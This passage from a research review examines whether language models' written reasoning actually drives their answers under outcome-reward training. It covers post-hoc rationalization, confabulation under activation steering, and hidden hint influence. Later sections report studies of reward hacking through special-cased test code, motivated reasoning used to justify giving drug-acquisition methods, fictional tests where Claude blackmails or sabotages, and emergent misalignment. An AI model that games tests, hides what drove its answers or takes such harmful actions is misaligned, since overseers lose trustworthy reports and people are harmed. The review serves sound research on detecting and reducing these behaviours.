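Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, which many methods divide by. With q = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the numerators are again +0.63 and −0.07. Since correct traces always get positive credit and incorrect traces always get negative credit, Wen and colleagues conclude that q keeps rising.

The assumption that α exceeds β is plausible, because sound arguments usually lead to right answers more often than unsound ones. But it is only about averages, so a minority of incorrect traces can still succeed often. In the animal example, the false premise and the empty rationales are both incorrect. Their combined success rate is about 24%, so as a class they get negative credit, as the theorem requires, even though the false premise gets +0.63.

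Suppose each round of training reweights the shares in proportion to success rates, as answer-blind filtering does. After three rounds, the derivation and the false premise have each grown from 5% to about 45%, and the empty rationales have shrunk to 9%. Most incorrect traces now use the false premise, which usually succeeds, so β has risen to 78%. As the empty rationales disappear, β approaches α, the credit for both the derivation and the false premise falls toward zero, and correct reasoning levels off at about half of all traces.

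Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training, which would widen the gap between sound and unsound reasoning. The answer term works against this because it tends to raise the chance of a right answer after every rationale, including bad ones. They acknowledge that biases from earlier training may happen to produce right answers, and that the reward could then strengthen incorrect reasoning. Their theorem covers only the training questions.

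Their experiments partly support this. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcome rewards, and counted an attempt as successful only if the answer was right and a judge model accepted the reasoning. With up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. When only the answer counted, the untrained model caught up, which suggests that many of its right answers came from faulty reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets and absent on another that included a lot of physics.

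When the researchers repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps. But on the easier training questions, a substantial fraction of the reasoning was still flawed after 180 steps, even though nearly all the answers were right.

In another experiment, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning hardly changed during training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found flawed reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the correct answers from three models. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily, but its share stayed near 30%. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a similar figure, 26%, for the same family of models. All these numbers depend on judge models, and Ding and colleagues found that many judges flag trivial faults such as unsimplified fractions.

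The theorem is compatible with the reward strengthening both sound and flawed solutions while the flawed share of correct answers stays constant. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and 30% of correct answers always come from flawed reasoning, fully sound solutions rise from 14% of all responses to 42%, and flawed solutions with right answers rise from 6% to 18%.

However, when Ding and colleagues treated the flawed solutions as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but reached significantly higher accuracy on AIME 2024. They conclude that flawed solutions help a weak model improve but later limit its progress.

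### Questions the model has already seen

The assumption that α exceeds β is least likely to hold when the model already remembers the answer. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time after an empty rationale but only 90% of the time after a derivation, because working the problem out can introduce mistakes. If 10% of rationales are derivations, the average reward is 0.981. An empty rationale then earns 0.009 more than average and a derivation 0.081 less, so training slowly teaches the model to stop deriving the answer.

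Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found signs of such recall in a four-billion-parameter model trained on outcome rewards. In a "miracle step", the model abruptly writes the correct result after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. The researchers had the model answer the same problems without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those the model had answered correctly through other kinds of faulty reasoning. Having the correct answer among 64 candidates falls well short of knowing it, but these are competition problems with a wide range of possible answers, and Mang and colleagues consider memorization a likely contributor.

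*To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) studies how memorized answers affect later training. Developers often take reinforcement-learning questions from collections that the model has already seen. The researchers recreated this overlap with about 5,000 medical questions and a similar number of mathematics questions. They fine-tuned models mainly on the bare answers, with rationales for only a fifth of the data, and then ran reinforcement learning on the same questions.

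Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a medical test rose from 49.5% after fine-tuning to 61.2% after reinforcement learning. But a stronger model compared correct responses to the training questions and rated the rationales written after reinforcement learning as worse than those written before it.

In one example, the question described a patient with whooping cough, which is caused by the bacterium *Bordetella pertussis*, and the correct option concerned the growth medium used to identify that bacterium. The model named a different bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, attributed the whooping-cough toxin's mechanism to it, and falsely claimed that the medium selects for it. The model still chose the correct option, so the response earns the full outcome reward.

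Lin and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the model. After reinforcement learning, the answer was much more prominent in the network's early layers, from the beginning of the response. They also compared how well the model predicted a finished response with the reasoning first and with the answer first. On mathematics questions from the training set, the advantage of putting the reasoning first was 14.84 units in the original model, 6.08 after fine-tuning and 0.93 after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, which they treated as unseen, the advantage fell less, from 13.72 to 6.92 and then 4.28.

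These results fit the idea that the model retrieves an answer and then writes reasons for it, but they don't isolate the cause. Most of the drop in the ordering measure came from fine-tuning on answers, before any outcome reward. MATH-500 is also an imperfect comparison, because Lin and colleagues cite evidence that a related model had memorized many problems from the collection that includes MATH-500. The comparison of rationales didn't include a model trained the same way on unseen questions, so some of the decline may be unrelated to overlap.

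Their remedy uses answer-conditioned traces as examples of what to avoid. For each question, the model also writes eight responses after being shown the correct answer. A correct response written without seeing the answer gets an extra reward only if a judge model prefers it to those eight more than half the time. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.4% on six medical tests, compared with 53.0% after ordinary outcome-reward training, and the judge rated its rationales higher.

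## Whether the written reasoning decides the answer

A justification learned in training can affect later choices only if the model's answers depend on what it writes. Researchers test this dependence in several ways, and the results can look contradictory because the tests measure different things.

### What each test can show

Cox and colleagues asked small models whether sentences contain an anachronism. In one sentence, a man at the bombardment of Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. Suppose a model writes that the battle took place in 1945 and the iPhone came out in 2007, then answers "yes". A researcher has five main ways to check whether the answer depended on that reasoning.

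The researcher can cut the trace short, perhaps after "1945", and make the model answer immediately. Repeating this at many points shows when the answer becomes settled. If "yes" is as probable after the first few words as after the whole trace, the later words made no difference.

Researchers can test whether a model needs its reasoning trace by removing it, for instance by putting an ellipsis in its place. If the answer stays the same, that is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't need the trace. A changed answer is harder to interpret, because a model that has always reasoned before answering may fail just because the format is unfamiliar. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem with their own tests in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*.

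A third option is to replace the model's reasoning with a misleading trace, such as one claiming that soldiers carried iPhones in 1945. This shows whether written reasoning can change the answer, but not whether the model relied on the reasoning it wrote itself. Liu and colleagues also substitute reasoning about an unrelated problem. If the answer stays the same, the content of the trace didn't matter, although the extra computation from writing more tokens might have.

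The researcher can also examine the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each token, before it writes anything. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict the final answer from these activations. Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about the coming answer, but the model may not be using that information.

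Steering tests whether a model uses the "yes" or "no" information in its activations. The researcher adds numbers to the activations to push them from "no" towards "yes", or the reverse, and checks whether the answer flips. If it does, the push caused the change, but it may have acted on the reasoning, directly on the answer, or on both.

### Causal importance during outcome-reward training

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the cutting test into a score. Let y be the answer the model finally gave, T the number of tokens in its trace, and p_k the probability of y when the model has seen the question and only the first k tokens. The score is

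causal importance = (1/T) · Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probabilities are. With H(p) for the entropy of an event that has probability p, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

Suppose a model gives its final answer a probability of 25% for the first half of the trace and 100% from then on. The divergence is 0.55 bits in the first half and zero in the second, so the score is about 0.27. If the probability is 100% from the first token, the score is zero.

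The score can miss the influence of a trace's opening sentence. In the invented octagon example, a model with the answer-first habit began its trace with "The answer is 16" and then argued for that number. Cutting the trace anywhere after that sentence would leave the answer unchanged, so the score would be close to zero even if the sentence decided the answer. A low score therefore shows that the answer was settled early, but not necessarily before the model wrote anything.

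Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as small sudokus, matrix manipulation and letter counting. Each run used 20,000 examples, an outcome reward, and traces of up to 1,024 tokens. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Across all tasks, the gain in accuracy did not correlate significantly with the change in causal importance.

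The traces often became less informative too. Yu and colleagues deleted any explicit statement of the answer from each trace, then asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer from what remained, both with and without the original question. The two results agreed less often after training on 17 tasks. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B learned to write only "reasoning process here", placeholder text copied from its instructions, before solving a number puzzle.

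To check whether the reasoning had helped, the researchers trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where the traces ended up with both low causal importance and low informativeness, the direct-answer copies were about five points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. The low scores therefore seem to mark tasks on which the reasoning did not help. On such tasks, an outcome reward can hardly strengthen good reasons or weaken bad ones.

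The decline doesn't occur on every task. When Yu and colleagues repeated the training on the hardest level of a collection of competition mathematics, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51. Accuracy gained 45 points, so the 50-point mark from the puzzle results isn't a general threshold. Training seems to make the answer depend more on the trace when the model can't learn the task without reasoning through it. In contrast, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a drop of 10 to 14 points in faithfulness, meaning how well a trace reflects the process that produced the answer, after standard outcome-reward training.

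### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks with causal importance near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write clear solutions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers, and then trained it with the usual outcome reward.

Without the fine-tuning, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. It ended between 0.18 and 0.28 with two or eight example traces, and reached about 0.4 with 64 or 512. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without example traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. After this training, the model listed the intermediate matrices in a matrix puzzle, where before it had only restated the task.

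o3-mini wrote the example traces from the question alone. Yu and colleagues didn't test traces written to fit a known answer. If those also made the model depend more on its reasoning, fine-tuning on them could teach it a bad reason and make its answers depend on that reason. But they might have the opposite effect, because when a trace states its answer early, the later steps have little influence on it.

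The second remedy needs no example traces. The researchers added causal importance to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + β · causal importance

Each trace was cut at only ten points to save computation. With β = 1, causal importance rose, and final accuracy was about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The bonus gave the model no new information about how to solve a task, so it didn't reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no correct answers.

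Other researchers have proposed similar rewards. *CRoS* (2026) ranks the correct responses to each question by how much the trace contributes to the answer, and gives higher-ranked responses a larger bonus. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes dropping a random step from the trace during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes.

These rewards favour reasoning that affects the answer, whether or not the reasoning is true. The premise that the largest animal always lives longest could earn a high reward under any of them, because it usually leads to the right answer and the answer depends on it. Such rewards may make a trace a better record of how the model reached its answer, but they also make false reasons affect that answer more.

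### Answers that the model has before it reasons

Cox and colleagues looked in the activations of five models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, for the answer each model would later give. For each task, they averaged the activations just before the trace in cases where the model went on to answer "yes", and subtracted the average for "no". The difference is a direction, w, and their probe measures how closely the activations for a new question line up with it.

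The probe's AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 model-task pairs. The table compares the probe with the removal and replacement tests, giving the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgments | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
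| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where reasoning improved accuracy most. This suggests the models worked out many of those answers while writing their reasoning.

On that task, removing the trace changed none of Qwen2.5-3B's 50 sampled answers, yet the model lost almost 11 points of accuracy when Cox and colleagues told it to answer without reasoning. The prompt in the removal test still contained worked examples with their reasoning, which probably made the questions easier. The removal test may therefore understate how much the models need to reason.

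To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token after the prompt:

new activations = old activations + α · w

Steering the models this way flipped more answers than steering them equally hard in random directions, for every model and task. For example, one question was whether a sentence about Lionel Messi, the footballer, shooting a free throw was plausible. The unsteered model correctly answered that it wasn't. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible.

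Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, meaning that the model invents a false premise from which the wrong answer follows. A judge model sorted a random sample of 200 flipped responses and found 47 confabulations and 40 responses whose premises were true but didn't support the answer. Another 108 had both faults, and the judge labelled the remaining five as sound. When it sorted the same responses again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

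The responses with true premises show that the push can change an answer without changing the reasons, and the confabulations show that it can also produce reasons to fit the answer. But the researchers were still pushing when the model wrote its final choice, so the confabulations don't show that the invented reasons helped produce that choice.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 on both test sets. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the decision may have changed during the reasoning.

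Steering these models led them to give some strange justifications for their choices. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasoned that the user might want the song, that the tool was for volume, and that it should therefore set the volume to 100. On one test set, steering made this model call a tool in 62 of 100 cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of those responses, and in 53 they found invented facts or intentions.

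The same push flipped only 29% of decisions when Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning. With reasoning, the model may write a justification for calling the tool and then act on it. The push is also applied at many more tokens when the model reasons, which alone could explain the difference. Applying the push only during the reasoning, and stopping before the decision, would help separate these explanations.

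### Not needed, but still followed

The results for anachronisms seem to conflict. Removing the reasoning changed at most 14% of the answers, which suggests that the models didn't need it, but replacing it with a misleading trace changed more than half, which suggests that it strongly influenced their answers.

Both can be true because the tests make different comparisons. Removal compares the probability of the model's answer after its own trace with the probability of the same answer after an ellipsis, while replacement compares it with the probability after a misleading trace. Suppose the probability is 97% after the model's own trace, 95% after an ellipsis and 30% after a misleading trace. The model's own reasoning then adds only two percentage points, but misleading reasoning would usually change its answer.

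Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model has an answer before it reasons but changes it when the written reasoning supports a different one. To create the misleading traces, GPT-5 made small edits to each model's own reasoning, such as adding a negation, so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it.

In the experiment, researchers supplied the bad argument, but a model that has learned to write bad arguments could supply its own. It might then follow them even on questions it would have answered correctly without reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would write an argument against its own first answer. The steering results suggest that a model often writes reasons to fit its early answer, in which case a bad reason would only confirm a choice the model was already going to make.

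How often a model follows an opposing argument seems to depend on how sure it was beforehand. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's initial belief from the probabilities it gave each option when answering directly, and treated the belief as strong when most of the probability was on one option. They then gave the model another model's rationale for a different answer and counted how often it switched to that answer.

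| Reader and question set | Strong belief | Medium | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, everyday knowledge | 51% | 72% | 83% |
| OLMo2-7B, everyday knowledge | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Mistral-7B, social situations | 38% | 57% | 70% |
| OLMo2-7B, social situations | 42% | 43% | 57% |

Models with strong beliefs still followed the opposing rationale between 38% and 51% of the time, although Wan and colleagues emphasize how hard such beliefs are to change. Models with weak beliefs followed it in most cases, so a learned justification probably has the most influence on questions where the model has no clear first answer.

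Initial beliefs also affected what the models wrote. When Mistral-7B was more confident, it tended to write shorter rationales that supported its initial answer and included less about why the other options were wrong. In those cases, the influence runs mainly from the answer to the reasons. This may partly explain why reasoning did not improve Mistral-7B's accuracy on the everyday-knowledge questions, which was 71.1% without reasoning and 69.0% with it.

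### Reasoning towards a hinted answer

A hint in the prompt can lead a model to argue for the hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. They counted a response as motivated reasoning if the model chose the hinted option only when the prompt included the hint. They then excluded traces that mentioned the hint, leaving cases where the hint's influence was hidden from a reader of the written reasoning.

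The most effective hint presented the option as the model's own earlier answer and asked it to explain its reasoning. Strandberg and colleagues did much the same to people by presenting altered political answers as the participants' own and asking for explanations. A hint giving an expert's supposed opinion was less effective, and one hiding the answer in a formatting tag was the least effective.

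A probe could partly predict which responses would be motivated before the models wrote any reasoning, with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. This is well above chance but leaves many cases uncertain. Some switches may have developed during the reasoning, or the probe may have missed signs already there.

The researchers also trained probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on one set of questions, the probes' accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell in the middle to close to the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. However, probes could often recover the hint at the end even when the model had rejected it, so this doesn't prove that the hint decided the answer. The researchers also didn't alter any traces, so their results can't show whether the arguments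 written for the hinted option helped produce the final choice.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used hints to test whether models disclose what influenced them. Cox and colleagues report that the models in that paper disclosed using a hint in less than 20% of samples. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, summarize the paper's result on outcome-reward training as an early rise in faithfulness that stopped short of the maximum. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) cites the 2025 paper as evidence that outcome rewards raise accuracy without making traces faithful.

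A reasoning trace that leaves out the real cause of an answer can still influence that answer, so the reasoning may have an effect even when models rarely mention the cause. In the loan experiment, the model's recommendations usually followed reasoning that never mentioned nationality, even after researchers switched the nationality.

### Models trained to justify a known answer

Liu and colleagues trained a model to reason post hoc so that they could check whether their tests would detect it. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think and three kinds of puzzle, chosen because another small model solved them less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% with it. Each training prompt included the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning to support it. The training response was a sound reasoning trace followed by that answer.

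Their measure of whether the model needs its trace is

necessity = (log p_with − log p_without) / −(log p_with + log p_without)

where p_with is the probability of the answer after the trace and p_without is its probability when the prompt tells the model not to reason. If the trace raises the probability from 20% to 90%, necessity is about 0.88. If the probability is the same either way, necessity is zero. As training went on, necessity fell compared with a copy trained on the same traces without the answer in the prompt, so the measure detected the post-hoc reasoning.

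This is a useful check on the measure but weak evidence about STaR. Liu and colleagues left the correct answer in the prompt during both training and testing, so the model could always copy it without reasoning, but STaR deletes the hint before training. A closer test would be to train a model on answer-conditioned traces with the answer deleted from the prompt, then apply the removal and replacement tests to new questions.

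### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues and Cox and colleagues used models that weren't originally reasoning models and that wrote short traces. Current reasoning models may write many thousands of tokens on problems they can't solve immediately.

The best evidence on larger models comes from Boppana and colleagues, who studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used a probe to predict the model's final answer at each stage of the written reasoning, and asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had indicated an answer. On a broad test of mostly factual knowledge, the probe could often identify the answer near the start, long before the text indicated it. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance and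 became more accurate as the text came to indicate the answer.

The researchers compared how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the trace went on. A difference near zero means the answer emerged inside the model and in the text at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast between the two question types was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

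Even on the factual test, some traces seemed to change the answer. One question was about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe on DeepSeek-R1's activations at first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2. Partway through the trace, the difference between the two versions came up, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer.

The probe could generally identify the answer earlier in larger models of the DeepSeek-R1 family, so a stronger model may have less need to reason about any given question. But people also give stronger models harder problems, where the answer is more likely to depend on the written reasoning.

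Cox and colleagues ran a smaller check on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Their probe did considerably worse on it than on the other models for every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. They suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer while writing. If so, the findings about early answers in small models may not apply to reasoning models, whose written reasoning may have more influence on the answer.

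Neither study gave these larger models misleading traces, so the results don't show how easily a bad argument could sway them. *Of Chains and Gains* cites a 2026 finding by Jia and Mu that models follow a corrupted step less often after training for reasoning. However, a justification learned in training might appear throughout the trace rather than in a single step.

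## Whether trained reasons carry over to new choices

Each of the tests of causal importance covers only one answer, but the loop can form only if a reason learned with one choice also changes a different choice later. The commuter's excuse, for example, mattered only when she moved to a new district and had to choose again.

A model's choices can also shape its reasons. Training may give a model a habit of choosing a certain kind of option, and the model may then invent reasons for that option in new situations. Training may instead give the model a reason that leads it to choices the training never covered. The two cases look much the same from the outside, because in both the model makes a choice and gives a reason for it.

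### Identical choices, different reasons

An experiment can separate them by keeping the choices in the training data fixed and changing only the reasons. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a model on the same thousand travel questions, and every answer recommends the bus. The reason given is always that the bus is cheap in one copy's training text, and that it causes little pollution in the other's. The developer then asks both copies to choose between a cheap flight and a more expensive train.

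Write x for a training question, a for the recommendation, and r₁ and r₂ for the two reasons. The copies train on (x, r₁, a) and (x, r₂, a), and the effect of the reasons on a new question x′ is

p₁(a′ | x′) − p₂(a′ | x′)

where a′ is the choice of the flight. If the reasons are alike in length and tone, a reliable difference must come from their content, since the recommendations were identical.

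A third copy, trained only on the recommendations, would show what the model learns without the reasons. The developer could also stop the copies from writing reasons on the new question. If their choices no longer differed, training probably influenced them through the written reasoning. If their choices still differed, training had changed the model's preferences more directly.

### Choices that bend later reasons

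Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied how a trained choice affects later reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct in five settings. One rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. The other four rewarded it for preferring, respectively, a safe option, a risky option, a smaller benefit now, and a larger benefit later.

In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training question, giving its reasoning before its answer. The researchers trained it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one. They then tested it on new questions while giving it written principles that opposed what it had learned. For example, the model trained to prefer immediate benefits had to follow principles that favoured long-term value.

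As training went on, the models followed the principles less often. Their reasoning mostly applied the principles at first, but later reinterpreted them to allow the choice the models had learned. One test prompt was a request for ways to get illegal drugs without getting caught. After one round of training, the model reasoned that the request was harmful and planned to describe the dangers of drugs and the importance of seeking help. After four rounds, it reasoned that the request did not directly violate the principle of harmlessness because it did not explicitly promote hate or harm towards anyone. It then planned an overview of methods, including online marketplaces and drug dealers.

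A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning on a scale from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Motivated reasoning became more common in all five settings. One of the researchers also rated 50 responses from one setting. Their scores matched the judge's exactly on 27 responses and were within one point on 46.

The model first saw the principles in the test, so it can't have copied its arguments about them from its training text. It must have produced those arguments to fit a choice it already favoured. Training may still have taught it some general reasons for that choice, since each preferred response included reasoning.

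The test prompt also encouraged justification. In the four settings about risk and timing, the model had to say what it wanted to do, then explain how each principle supported that choice. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes everything in one response, so it has already read the principles when it states its preference. The prompt also stayed the same from round to round, so it can't alone explain why the reasoning changed. When the researchers simply told the model to follow the principles, it did so more often, but in most settings it still complied less as training went on.

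These results come from one small model, with a single training run per setting and tasks that don't require written reasoning. *Follow the Norm* (2026) reports a similar shift in another setting. After fine-tuning on examples of people breaking norms, 85% of a LLaMA model's stated reasons appealed to self-interest, while the original model mostly cited safety rules. But the training data contained self-interested reasons, so the model may have copied them. A Qwen model gave such reasons even before training.

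### Honest code, thoughts of cheating

The best-known evidence that reasons can change later choices comes from Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which expected a wrong result. To pass that test, the model had to cheat by special-casing, which means writing code that recognizes the faulty test and returns the wrong result it expects. The experiment went as follows:

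1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten responses to each problem and kept honest ones, then used a judge model and manual checks to remove any remaining cheats. This left 146 responses.
3. They deleted the instruction, so that each response seemed to follow an ordinary request.
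4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the result.

The trained model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training, even though its training data contained only honest solutions. Another copy, trained on the same responses but with the instruction left in place, cheated less often than before training.

The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces in the training data. It stated an intention to pass them in 32% of traces and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. In one response, the problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 as 20. The model considered adding a condition to work around the wrong expectation, but wrote a correct program. In another response, the model said it would return the wrong number in certain cases, but its code always returned the right one. The filter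 kept both responses because it checked only the code.

The method resembles STaR, except that the text deleted before training is a motive instead of an answer.

Both copies trained on the same reasoning and code, but only one copy's prompts included an instruction that explains the reasoning. That copy is following the instruction when it thinks about how to pass a faulty test, while the other has to learn to think this way in response to an ordinary programming problem.

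Readers of the post suggested several other explanations. The judge might have missed some cheating, but the researchers checked many responses by hand and had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The filter might also have selected for problems on which cheating is unnatural. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this bias, because even a problem that often leads to cheating will usually yield at least one honest response.

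A less obvious possibility is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text shows no sign of it. This seems to work mainly between copies of the same model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more when trained without the instruction than when trained with it, so a hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini can't be the whole cause.

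The different starting rates may explain why some models got worse and others better. A model that rarely thinks about cheating can learn to do so from these traces. One that already does has less to learn from the reasoning and may be more affected by the honest code that follows it. One commenter adds that models tend to keep their answers consistent with their reasoning, so models that get used to thinking about cheating could cheat more.

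To test this explanation, the researchers would need to train one copy of the model on the code without the reasoning, and another on reasoning rewritten to leave out the tests. Azarbal and colleagues agreed with commenters that both experiments would be valuable, but had run neither. If the effect disappeared without the reasoning, that would be strong evidence that the reasoning caused it.

### Refusals with better reasons

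A larger experiment at Anthropic used almost the same method to improve a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions in fictional tests. These tests give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model chose the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

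The researchers wrote similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which it didn't misbehave. This reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an added instruction. One such instruction described the model as strongly opposed to deception and willing to leave final decisions to humans. They again discarded any response in which the model misbehaved, and they deleted the instruction before training. Training on responses generated with the best instruction reduced the rate to about 3%.

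The model refused to misbehave in both sets of responses, but those written under the instruction contained more ethical reasoning. In one of those, the model noted that changing performance data would falsify records. In a response written without the instruction, it laid out the situation like a project brief and listed sabotage as an "ethical dilemma". Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 responses in each set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

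This comes close to holding the action fixed while changing the reasons, but a model can refuse the bait in many ways. The response about performance data also included plans to document the situation and raise objections through proper channels, which are actions as well as reasons. The reasoning also appeared in the visible response, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace.

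The two experiments suggest that a model can learn from motives that are absent from the filtered outcome. When the instruction given to OpenAI's model encouraged cheating, the trained model cheated more despite learning from honest code. Anthropic's instruction encouraged integrity, and the trained model behaved much better than one trained on ordinary refusals. Azarbal and others have since used the effect deliberately by having a model write responses under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, then training it on those responses under more permissive instructions.

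### The same answers with and without their reasoning

The most direct comparison trains on the same answers with and without the reasoning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional misalignment*, using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. They told Qwen3-32B to answer such questions incorrectly, "as if playing a game", and to respond normally to everything else. The model wrote a reasoning trace before each answer. The researchers then fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 on 6,000 of these responses with the traces, and separately on the same responses without them.

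Training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. To test for this, Dubiński and colleagues asked the trained models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had a judge model look for harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. The results below are for tests that included the exact instruction used in training:

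| Training data for DeepSeek-V3.1 | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers from Qwen3-32B writing without reasoning | 18.4% |
| Wrong answers from Qwen3-32B writing with reasoning, traces removed | 6.3% |
| The same answers with their traces | 3.1% |

Only the comparison between the last two rows isolates the effect of the reasoning. Keeping the traces halved the rate, but most of the drop from 18.4% occurred even without them. The data behind the first row also differed in other ways. According to the paper's appendix, those answers were at most eight words long, while the others had at least 20. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the format may also have helped lower the rate, because the responses without traces still contained the empty markers where the reasoning had been.

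They think the traces work by giving the wrong answers a harmless explanation, such as that the user wants an incorrect answer. The training formula suggests how this could happen. Fine-tuning on an answer y without its trace raises log p(y | x), which trains the model to give a false answer directly in response to the question. Including the trace r changes this term to log p(y | x, r). If the trace already leads to a particular false answer, that answer is highly probable, so training on it changes the model little. More of the training then goes into the reasoning that led to the lie, including the harmless purpose it gives.

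The models wrote no reasoning during the test, so the traces must have changed their answers without the models restating the learned reasons. This differs from the commuter, who recalled her excuse and then acted on it.

The effect is not yet well established, because each dataset had only three training runs and the result did not carry over to a second model. When the researchers swapped the two models' roles, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time after training on DeepSeek's full traces, compared with 15% to 16% in its baselines.

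### A harmless purpose for harmful code

A stated purpose can have a much larger effect when it appears in the user's request. Dubiński and colleagues revisited an earlier experiment in which models learned to write code with security flaws. In one dataset, users presented a plain programming task and the assistant replied with insecure code. In the other, the assistant gave exactly the same code, but the user had asked for flawed examples for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on security. GPT-4.1's rates of misaligned answers to the open-ended questions were:

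| User's request in training | Ordinary questions | Questions framed as class material |
|---|---|---|
| Plain programming task | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| Flawed code for a legitimate purpose | 0.2% | 8.0% |

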